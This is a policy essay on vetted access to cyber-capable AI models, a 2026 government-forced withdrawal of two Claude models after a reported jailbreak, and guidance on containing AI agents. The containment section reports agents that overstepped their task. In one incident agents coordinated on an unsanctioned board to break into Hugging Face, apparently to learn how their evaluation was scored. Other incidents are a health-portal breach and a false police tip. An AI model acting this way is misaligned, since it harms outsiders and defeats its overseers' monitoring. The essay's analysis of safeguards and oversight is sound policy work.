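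OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows with an example how approval changed what the models would do. When asked to write an exploit for a published vulnerability, the public version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a tool to detect vulnerable versions of the software. The version for verified defenders wrote the exploit and tested it locally, but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, wrote a program for attacking live targets and used it to break into a local test service.

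In August, OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more advanced research and test attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive requests, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95%. The requests involved advanced techniques such as bypassing logins. Approval for Blue therefore changes almost nothing for advanced work, but the figures do not measure its usefulness for ordinary defence.

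Refusals can harm defenders during an emergency. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that responders could not use frontier models during a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Defenders need to apply for vetted access before an emergency, because attackers do not have to wait for a verification team's approval.

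OpenAI has also offered larger subsidies. In September, it committed $1 billion to cheaper access, training and technical support for essential services in the United States and abroad, through OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. The intended recipients include water systems, electricity providers and local governments. Such organisations have long lacked the budget, staff and time for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Training and support therefore address a need that free access to a model would not. In a later announcement on US government use, OpenAI promised to approve every verified government entity for Blue at half the commercial price, though Red access would still cost the full price.

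### Checking customers along the supply chain

Banks have to verify a customer's identity before opening an account, a practice known as "know your customer". Microsoft proposed extending it to powerful AI in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023). Developers would have to know which cloud services run their models. For sensitive uses, the company that deals directly with the customer, whether developer, app maker or cloud provider, would have to know who that customer is.

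This division of responsibility makes sense because the developer often never meets the final user. If Anthropic approved a security firm and the firm built a public chatbot on Mythos, the firm's customers would have the restricted abilities without passing any check. Anthropic's current rules try to close this gap by requiring separate approval for each service. A firm may use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work that staff have reviewed. It cannot yet offer a product in which customers give the model their own instructions.

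A customer's cloud provider can also keep them from getting access. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of automated safety warnings, which Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support. Most Bedrock customers therefore cannot join the program through Bedrock, even if their own security is excellent.

Identity checks also have limits, because they can confirm that an applicant is a real penetration tester but not that the owner of each system they test has agreed to it. Both companies therefore monitor use after approval, and OpenAI requires legally binding agreements, according to it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*.

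### Who applies and who is refused

Anthropic's guide to its programme does not include the number of applications, approvals or refusals, and there are no independent figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether small firms or applicants from poorer countries are refused more often. Large companies and foundations got access to Mythos Preview in April, while an individual researcher could not apply for a Mythos model until October. Anthropic did not name the "more than 15" countries in its June expansion, but the figure suggests that most countries had no partner in that group.

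OpenAI's criteria could favour applicants who are already prominent. Approval for individuals depends partly on their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", according to OpenAI's help page. This is a sensible way to allocate a scarce resource, but the security chief of a large bank can demonstrate that ability more easily than the only technician at a rural clinic.

Refusing an honest defender is a false positive. The companies cannot measure exactly how often this happens, because they do not know which applicants are honest, but they could publish refusals and waiting times by country and size of organisation. They could also report how many rejected applicants are accepted when they reapply, which Anthropic allows after seven days. An applicant who gets in with better paperwork was probably a legitimate defender when first refused.

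### A general rule for tiers of access

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose sorting all AI systems by how freely people should be able to access them. "AI for Learning" would have deliberately limited abilities and be open to everyone, including anonymous users. "AI for Exploration" would serve researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that tighten as the systems become more capable. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" would be available only to vetted organisations, for approved purposes and with a record of every use.

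A system gets a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four scales, and the highest one decides:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

C stands for capability, A for how independently the system acts, D for how serious the consequences are in its field, and S for its intended use and demonstrated safety. A homework tutor that could also hack into banks would score 1 for its intended use but 3 for capability, and would belong in the top tier. Access may be no broader than a limit, B, which falls as C, A or D rises and can increase as a system proves safer.

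Toh and Jain want independent public bodies to set the tiers. This would be a real improvement on the current arrangement, in which Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models and also decide who may use them. They admit that restricting frontier systems concentrates power, and rely on broad access to the middle tier to reduce this effect.

B considers a model's danger but not its benefits. A model that finds software flaws is dangerous, but keeping it from maintainers leaves those flaws for attackers to exploit, so tighter access can increase risk. B also sets access by a model's highest score, so the public could not use a frontier chatbot even to write letters. Anthropic's current approach excludes far fewer people because it blocks hacking requests and leaves the rest of the model open. A better rule would weigh, for each task, the harm that access might enable against the harm it might prevent.

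### Agentic inequality

Defenders increasingly use AI agents. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, examine what happens when some people have better agents than others. They separate three kinds of difference:

- **Availability** is whether someone can use an agent at all, given its price, the law and their own skills.
- **Quality** covers an agent's reasoning, speed and reliability, and the tools it can use.
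- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run at once.

Vetting affects all three, though unevenly. Free users have no access to Anthropic's programme, and an individual with Defense Access gets a more restricted agent than a testing firm does. Anthropic's caps of 75 and 25 apply to people, so they do little to limit how many agents a wealthy company runs. Sharp and colleagues compare running many agents to directing a workforce, so they expect the effects to differ from those of earlier technology gaps. More agents do not always help, because similar agents tend to repeat one another's work.

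They also argue that agents compete directly with each other. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose in negotiations, but leaves open whether this is worse than existing inequality. It also argues that agents could help ordinary people against the online platforms that now have great power over them. In security, attackers' agents compete with defenders' agents, and a clinic with no agent may face an attacker with hundreds.

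Sharp and colleagues do not say how equal access should be. They see promise in "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones. They stress that people need skills and support as well as access. For software security, a basic entitlement might be free scans for hospitals and volunteer projects, and paid staff to write and install the patches. Anthropic's and OpenAI's subsidies cover parts of this, but each company chooses the recipients and can stop paying.

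## The forced withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone within hours. Selected US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. There was no agreed way to judge whether the danger justified a recall, and people who depended on the models had no warning. Federal officials have since gained more say over which models companies release, but users still have little protection against another sudden shutdown.

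### From a jailbreak report to a worldwide shutdown

Fable 5 was open to the public, while only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

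Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and competes with it. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the finding to the Treasury Secretary. A day of tense calls between officials and Anthropic followed, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

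The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The department also threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

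The two sides describe the danger very differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In this account, Anthropic refused and the order was a last resort. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents this account alongside the company's. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that recalling models for such findings would halt new releases across the industry.

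Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, withdrawing Fable deprived attackers of very little. But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. A bypass that unlocks one blocked behaviour may unlock others, and officials could hardly rule that out in a day. Thousands of hours of testing before the launch had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. That makes the worst case less likely but does not rule it out.

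The government has done little to support its side in public. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but said that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did such assessments. S&P Global (2026) reported that other departments had not reviewed the order. According to Anthropic, the center later tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, including the filter whose failure had prompted the recall, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

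### The new classifier and the severity score

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though the announcement does not include a figure for the increase.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique and is little guide to how well the next one would be blocked. Anthropic also maintains that the bypass reached only into the safety margin and unlocked routine defensive work. If so, programmers now put up with more false positives so that Anthropic can block something weaker models will do anyway. The change makes more sense if the government was right about the danger, or if Anthropic made it simply to get the model back.

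Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any standard for how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a score with four parts:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
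- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone can learn the technique.

The proposal does not explain how to combine the four parts, and that choice matters a great deal. Suppose assessors score two hypothetical jailbreaks from 0 to 10 on each part.

| Invented jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Average | Product |
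| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple and famous, but unlocks nothing new | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Difficult and obscure, but very powerful | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 252 |

Averaging the scores rates the two as equally serious. Multiplying them gives the two different ratings, but it would also give zero to a devastating jailbreak that only a foreign intelligence service could discover.

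The score might have helped in June by showing where the two sides disagreed. Anthropic would have rated the capability gain in Amazon's report near zero, while Sacks's description implies a high score. Running the same test on weaker models could have settled much of the argument. Governments would still need to agree on what response each score justifies. Anthropic promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks and to have staff monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, but its June proposal set no score at which a model should be withdrawn.

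### Who lost access

| Group | What they lost | When they got it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5's general users, in every country | Anthropic's best public model; older ones, including Opus 4.8, stayed available | From 1 July |
| Over 100 selected US companies and federal agencies | Mythos 5 | After the approval of 26 June |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | Mythos 5, or the prospect of it | Still waiting on 30 June |
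| Anthropic's foreign staff | Both models | Mythos 5 after 26 June, Fable 5 once the controls ended |

Most general users could return to Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before. The shutdown would have caused much more disruption if Fable had been out for a year. Businesses that had already built Fable into their products were worse off, because software that calls a missing model can stop working. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. This is the company's own account in a lawsuit, and Fable had been available for only three days before the shutdown.

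Security teams lost a tool with no public equivalent. More than a hundred technology executives, including some from Adobe, Google and Zoom, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that the order shortened defenders' head start. The suspension did hurt defenders, but the harm is easy to overstate. Glasswing had already found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them, so losing help with patches for two weeks probably mattered more than losing new discoveries.

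The order's effect on foreign staff could have undermined its purpose. Rozenshtein points out that such a control might keep some of the researchers needed to fix a model's safety problem from using that model. Gloster expected similar trouble at other security companies, where American and foreign engineers work in the same teams.

Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. Rasser argues that unpredictable shutdowns push customers towards cheaper Chinese models. This is plausible, though he doesn't say how many customers switched because of the June order.

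### Nationality as a test of risk

The government's case for restricting access by nationality starts with its fear of foreign military intelligence. Lutnick's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence use by a set of countries that includes China and Russia. Anthropic cannot easily tell a student in Shanghai from an intelligence officer who types the same request, and US courts can punish an American who misuses a model much more easily than they can punish a foreign officer. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, adds in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that leaks matter more now that the United States has a capable rival, and that no technical fix is permanent. On this reasoning, a broad ban was a sensible precaution while officials investigated. Reinsch does not go that far, and he warns that excessive controls encourage other countries to develop alternatives.

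Nationality, however, is a poor filter for risk, because it blocks billions of people with no connection to any military and lets through every American criminal and any foreign spy using an American's account. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule Commerce cited covers particular countries, whereas the order covered all foreign nationals. The order treated permanent residents of the United States as Americans, but not engineers on temporary work visas. What someone asks the model to do and whether a known organisation vouches for them would both be better evidence of risk than nationality.

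It is also doubtful that export law covers people who only use a model. The law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who prompts Fable receives an answer and never sees the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which the export-control bureau said potential access to technology is not a release.

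Commerce could argue that foreign laboratories copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. The essay's response is that people can also reverse-engineer finished software, yet the rule on releases to foreigners excludes such software. Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible for the weights, and arguable for particular outputs that would help build an attack tool, but a ban on all access is harder to defend. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

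### What a narrower order or a prepared fallback would have needed

Two weeks later, Commerce itself wrote a narrower rule. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the department's letter of 26 June allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. If the first letter had included the same exemptions, many defenders would have kept working. Officials would have needed a list of trusted organisations in advance, and Anthropic could have supplied a first draft because it had already chosen its Glasswing partners.

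Separating Fable's public users by nationality would have been much harder. Anthropic would have had to record the citizenship and residence status of hundreds of millions of people before the order came, since a user's location does not reveal either. Collecting this data for a rare emergency would create a privacy risk. Business customers would also have had to trace every internal tool and automated process that sends requests to the model, because a foreign colleague may be using it without logging in to Claude. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that companies start mapping these connections now.

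Limiting access by task would have avoided the question of nationality. Anthropic could have extended its fallback to all programming requests while officials examined Amazon's report, and left Fable available for translation or schoolwork. This would have relied on a classifier when officials had just lost confidence in Anthropic's classifiers, but separating programming from schoolwork is much easier than separating defensive security work from an attack.

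The substitute model existed throughout, but many customers had no way to switch to it. Greenberg Traurig advises customers to find out which of their systems call the affected models, check that their contracts, data rules and testing requirements permit a replacement, and keep a record of the change. Anthropic could help by testing the switch with customers beforehand. A weaker model would not have been enough for Mythos users, so they needed to agree on another substitute with Anthropic in advance, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

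Rasser proposes matching the legal remedy to the danger. A narrow jailbreak would require a patch and monitoring, and moderate help to attackers would lead to narrower access and more detailed logs. A dangerous capability behind safeguards that people can bypass would justify temporary restrictions, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. Anthropic's description of the June bypass would place it in the least serious category, while Sacks's would place it close to the most serious, so the scheme would work only with an assessor whom both sides trust.

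### Who may block a model in the United States

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that was supposed to make government involvement voluntary. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order bars using these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. Its main provision for sharing AI's benefits directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

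After the export-control letter, companies could see what could happen if they displeased the government. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration had approved a broad launch by 8 July.

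In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that no single step created the licensing system, but the threat of export controls made the voluntary process compulsory in practice. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August and has not published it. Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, that the public therefore does not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

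Kessler's testimony supports Conner's reading. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they do not follow the order's process. But the system's legal basis remains weak, and a company willing to go to court might win. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but fears that secrecy makes it easy to reward allies and punish critics. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Neither fact proves that the government was retaliating, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

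In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Good auditors might find a weakness like the one Amazon reported before a model launches, which would make emergency recalls less likely.

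Congress could give the power to block models a stronger legal basis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. MONITOR goes furthest and would require approval before release.

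Anthropic has said since June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set out in law. But Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill the company circulated in October could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

### Continuity of access and the right to appeal

The executive order protects neither. It does not require anyone to keep existing users supplied, and it states that it creates no right enforceable against the government in court. The accord's dated commitments concern safety teams, audits and controls, and do not mention customers who lose a model. Anthropic's own access remains conditional. Lutnick lifted the controls after the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on future models, but he reserved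 the power to reimpose them, as Sobhan reported.

The three congressional proposals would at least put the blocking power in a statute, and courts can usually review a federal regulator's decisions. But their shared structure guarantees neither continued service nor a quick appeal, and an ordinary lawsuit is too slow for an emergency. Legion sued 11 days after the shutdown, and Commerce lifted the controls a week after that.

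The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. Rasser proposes deadlines: officials would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim before imposing a temporary limit and 30 days to justify the limit in writing. If they missed a deadline, the limit would lapse. The 72 hours would also give a developer time to move hospitals and security teams to a substitute, if officials allowed the developer to warn those users.

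## Containing AI agents that go beyond their task

In June and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted on other organisations' computer systems without being asked. The Australian government and the Philadelphia police did not find out for months. The cyber agencies of five countries, Canada's AI safety institute, an international group of researchers and Microsoft now give organisations that run agents detailed advice on limiting such damage. Most of the advice adapts ordinary computer security, and there is little evidence yet of how well it works on agents in daily use. It also does little for outsiders harmed by an agent, or for clinics and small firms that can't afford to watch one around the clock.

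### Three incidents in two months

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

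Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face incident. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents worked together towards goals that none could have achieved alone. A monitor that checks each agent separately could therefore miss such an attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

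The month before, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Also in July, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so that check at the receiving end probably did more to prevent harm than anything Anthropic did. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real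 websites during evaluations and internal use. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The known damage in Australia and Philadelphia was small, but the delays would have been just as long if it had been large. Only the portal's operators could check what the agent had seen or changed, and for three months they had no reason to look.

In October, an international group of scientists warned that more damaging incidents would follow unless developers improved containment, according to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). Kervin's *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want developers to cut off internet access by default for models capable of hacking. This rule is reasonable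 for tests, where a simulated internet is often enough, but it does not help an organisation whose agent needs a connection to place orders or pay bills.

### How far the comparison with computer security goes

Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) had described this kind of failure in May. Their joint paper, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), warns that agents may use loopholes to achieve a goal in ways its owner never wanted. The agencies still regard AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" and advise organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks.

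US policy takes the same approach. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, quote the government's plan to build AI into existing incident-response doctrine. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices drawn explicitly from cybersecurity. The practices are mainly for companies that train and test agents, but the agencies say that organisations using agents may apply them too.

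The comparison has limits. CNAS, a think tank in Washington, points out that traditional software executes predefined instructions, whereas agents interpret what they read and choose their own actions, so an organisation has to trust an agent's judgement as well as its code. The Five Eyes agencies acknowledge that an agent may respond differently to two identical prompts, and that controls designed for human staff do not always work on agents. Because responses can vary, a successful test is less reassuring than it would be for a payroll program. Robert Saul, who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued in a conference abstract published by NIST (2026) that every phase of the standard response needs rethinking for AI, and that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their plans.

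### An agent that pays a hospital's suppliers

A hypothetical hospital pays 1,000 invoices a month, averaging £4,000 each. It wants an agent to read the invoices, match them to orders and deliveries, and pay the suppliers.

The Five Eyes agencies describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent. The case illustrates how such a failure could happen but is no evidence of how often it does.

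The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice to individuals in August after an agent incident. Read strictly, this advice would stop the hospital from letting an agent move money. The agent could still do most of the work by preparing payments for a person to release, and the plan below assumes this arrangement.

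Canada's AI safety institute has published a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute wrote it to keep agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks, according to the university's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*. Kervin (2026) writes in *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* that it covers both restricting what agents can reach and limiting the damage if something goes wrong. For the hospital, adapting the plan to risk could mean checking the company that supplies its oxygen more strictly than the one that supplies its stationery.

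### Owner, identity and permissions

The finance director owns the agent and names a deputy for absences. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which is for federal staff and separate from the playbook, advises pausing an agent whenever its ownership is unclear, for example after its owner leaves. The agent also gets its own login so investigators can tell its actions from a clerk's.

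Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also recommends that every agent have an identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. Its broader programme includes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft sells cloud services and security software, so it would profit from some of the controls it proposes, though governments that don't sell these products recommend the same controls. The case for giving each agent an identity and an owner rests on experience with human accounts. These two measures do little to prevent failures, but they make it easier to work out who is responsible afterwards.

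Permissions do more to prevent harm. The agent may read orders, delivery records and invoices and draft payments, but it may not add a supplier, change bank details or release money. Hospitals already divide these jobs between clerks to prevent fraud. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, explains that the possible damage from a failure grows with the permissions a user has granted. The comparison with computer security works best here, because the same restriction stops the agent from changing bank details by mistake, on its own initiative or on an attacker's orders.

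The limits have to be in the payment system as well as in the agent's instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. The payment system should also recheck permissions for every payment, since the Five Eyes scenario went wrong partly because nobody reviewed permissions after launch.

### Monitoring without exhausting the people who approve

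*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on agents advises organisations to monitor an agent without relying on its own account of its work. It cites Anthropic research showing that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The hospital should therefore compare bank statements with orders and deliveries every day, and store the agent's activity log where the agent cannot change it.

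Human approval is harder to get right. The Canadian guide for federal staff calls for a person to confirm any action that spends money, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. Bank transfers are often hard to reverse, so a person would have to confirm every invoice. But Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, both identify approval fatigue as a weakness, because people who see the same prompt all day start approving without looking. In Anthropic's data, experienced users used automatic approval more often but also interrupted their agents more often, so they were still overseeing the agents in a different way.

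A daily batch would satisfy both concerns. A clerk quickly checks the routine payments and releases them together, but examines the unusual ones individually. If 50 of the 1,000 monthly invoices are unusual and each takes five minutes, these individual checks take about four hours a month. Checking all 1,000 that way would take 83 hours, and the clerk would probably be paying little attention by the end.

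### Stop conditions and an outside switch

Instead of a single off switch, the companion report recommends responses that increase with the severity of the problem, from slowing an agent down to shutting it off. At the hospital, they might look like this:

| Warning sign | Automatic response | Who acts next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New supplier or changed bank details | Hold that payment | A clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file |
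| Twice the usual number of draft payments in an hour | Slow the agent down | The owner checks for a cause, such as a winter surge |
| Drafts with no matching order, or attempts to reach a system outside the task | Block new drafts and isolate the agent | The owner and the security team investigate |
| A payment that skipped approval, or altered records | Cut off all the agent's access | The duty manager switches to manual payment without waiting for the owner |

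The thresholds are guesses because the guidance gives no failure rates to base them on. The hospital could start with its own payment records and adjust the thresholds after each false alarm.

A cap on total spending protects the hospital even if every other control fails. The most it can lose is roughly:

Loss = payments per hour × average payment × hours until someone stops the agent

Suppose a fault lets the agent release one payment a minute from 8 p.m., and nobody notices until 8 a.m. It could send 720 payments totalling £2.88 million. If the bank releases no more than £300,000 in any 24 hours, about one and a half times the hospital's normal daily spending, the loss cannot exceed that limit.

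The means of stopping the agent must also be outside its control. Microsoft calls this a "safety brake" and wants high-consequence systems to have one that operators have tested. The companion report finds that regulators and developers in several countries agree. Their agreement makes a safety brake a sensible default, though it does not show how reliably such brakes work in an emergency. The hospital should be able to cancel the agent's login at both the bank and the finance system, so that a failure at one does not leave the agent running.

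### Notice, recovery and rehearsal

Stopping the agent does not recover payments already made. The hospital has to phone its bank at once to try to recall them, then tell the affected suppliers and the company that provided the agent. Legal reporting deadlines may also apply, but suppliers whose bank details are at risk need to know before those deadlines.

Organisations also need to receive information about incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA advise them to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents. A supplier may notice missing money before the hospital does, so the supplier needs a phone number that somebody answers. The Medicare and Philadelphia cases are the strongest evidence for this part of the plan, since the developers took months to tell the affected organisations what they needed to know.

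NIST, NSA and CISA count an unauthorised payment by an AI agent as a control incident only if nobody instructed the agent to make it. If a fraudster hides instructions in an invoice and the agent follows them, the instructed action does not count. The distinction helps identify the cause, but the supplier is short of money in either case, so the hospital's plan should cover both.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* tells government bodies to be able to restore the last known safe state. A hospital can restore its ledger from a backup, but it also needs a list of suppliers to pay first by hand, such as those providing oxygen and blood products, and staff who remember how to make those payments. The Canadian government guide recommends having people do an agent's tasks manually from time to time, both to compare results and to keep up their skills. It also suggests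 measuring how long it takes to pause the agent and fix the problem, and how many cases were affected.

The hospital can collect those figures in a rehearsal. Staff can submit a test invoice with changed bank details, see whether the payment stops, then cut off the agent and pay ten suppliers by hand. Most of the evidence for drills comes from cybersecurity, and the Canadian guide's two success stories are hypothetical. But a rehearsal would still show how well the hospital's own plan works, including whether the duty manager can find the switch.

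Casper and Mindermann judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and say developers need stronger incentives to use them.

### Harm to people who never used the agent

Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and the people whose data Medicare holds had no part in setting up the agents that affected them. They could not limit the agents' permissions or switch them off, and they gained nothing from the agents' work. Hugging Face was in an especially poor position because, according to a security executive, responders could not use frontier models during the break-in.

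Guidance for operators does little for people in this position. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the American practices leave victims dangerously exposed. One of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties, which partly answers this criticism, but all ten are voluntary. The Singapore companion report acknowledges that an organisation could follow all the report's principles and still harm people who have no part in operating the agent.

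Liability would give developers and operators a financial reason to protect outsiders. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. This would put the cost on the company best able to change the model. But a hospital that gave its agent unlimited access to the bank would deserve some of the blame, and a rule that always made the developer pay would weaken the hospital's reason to be careful.

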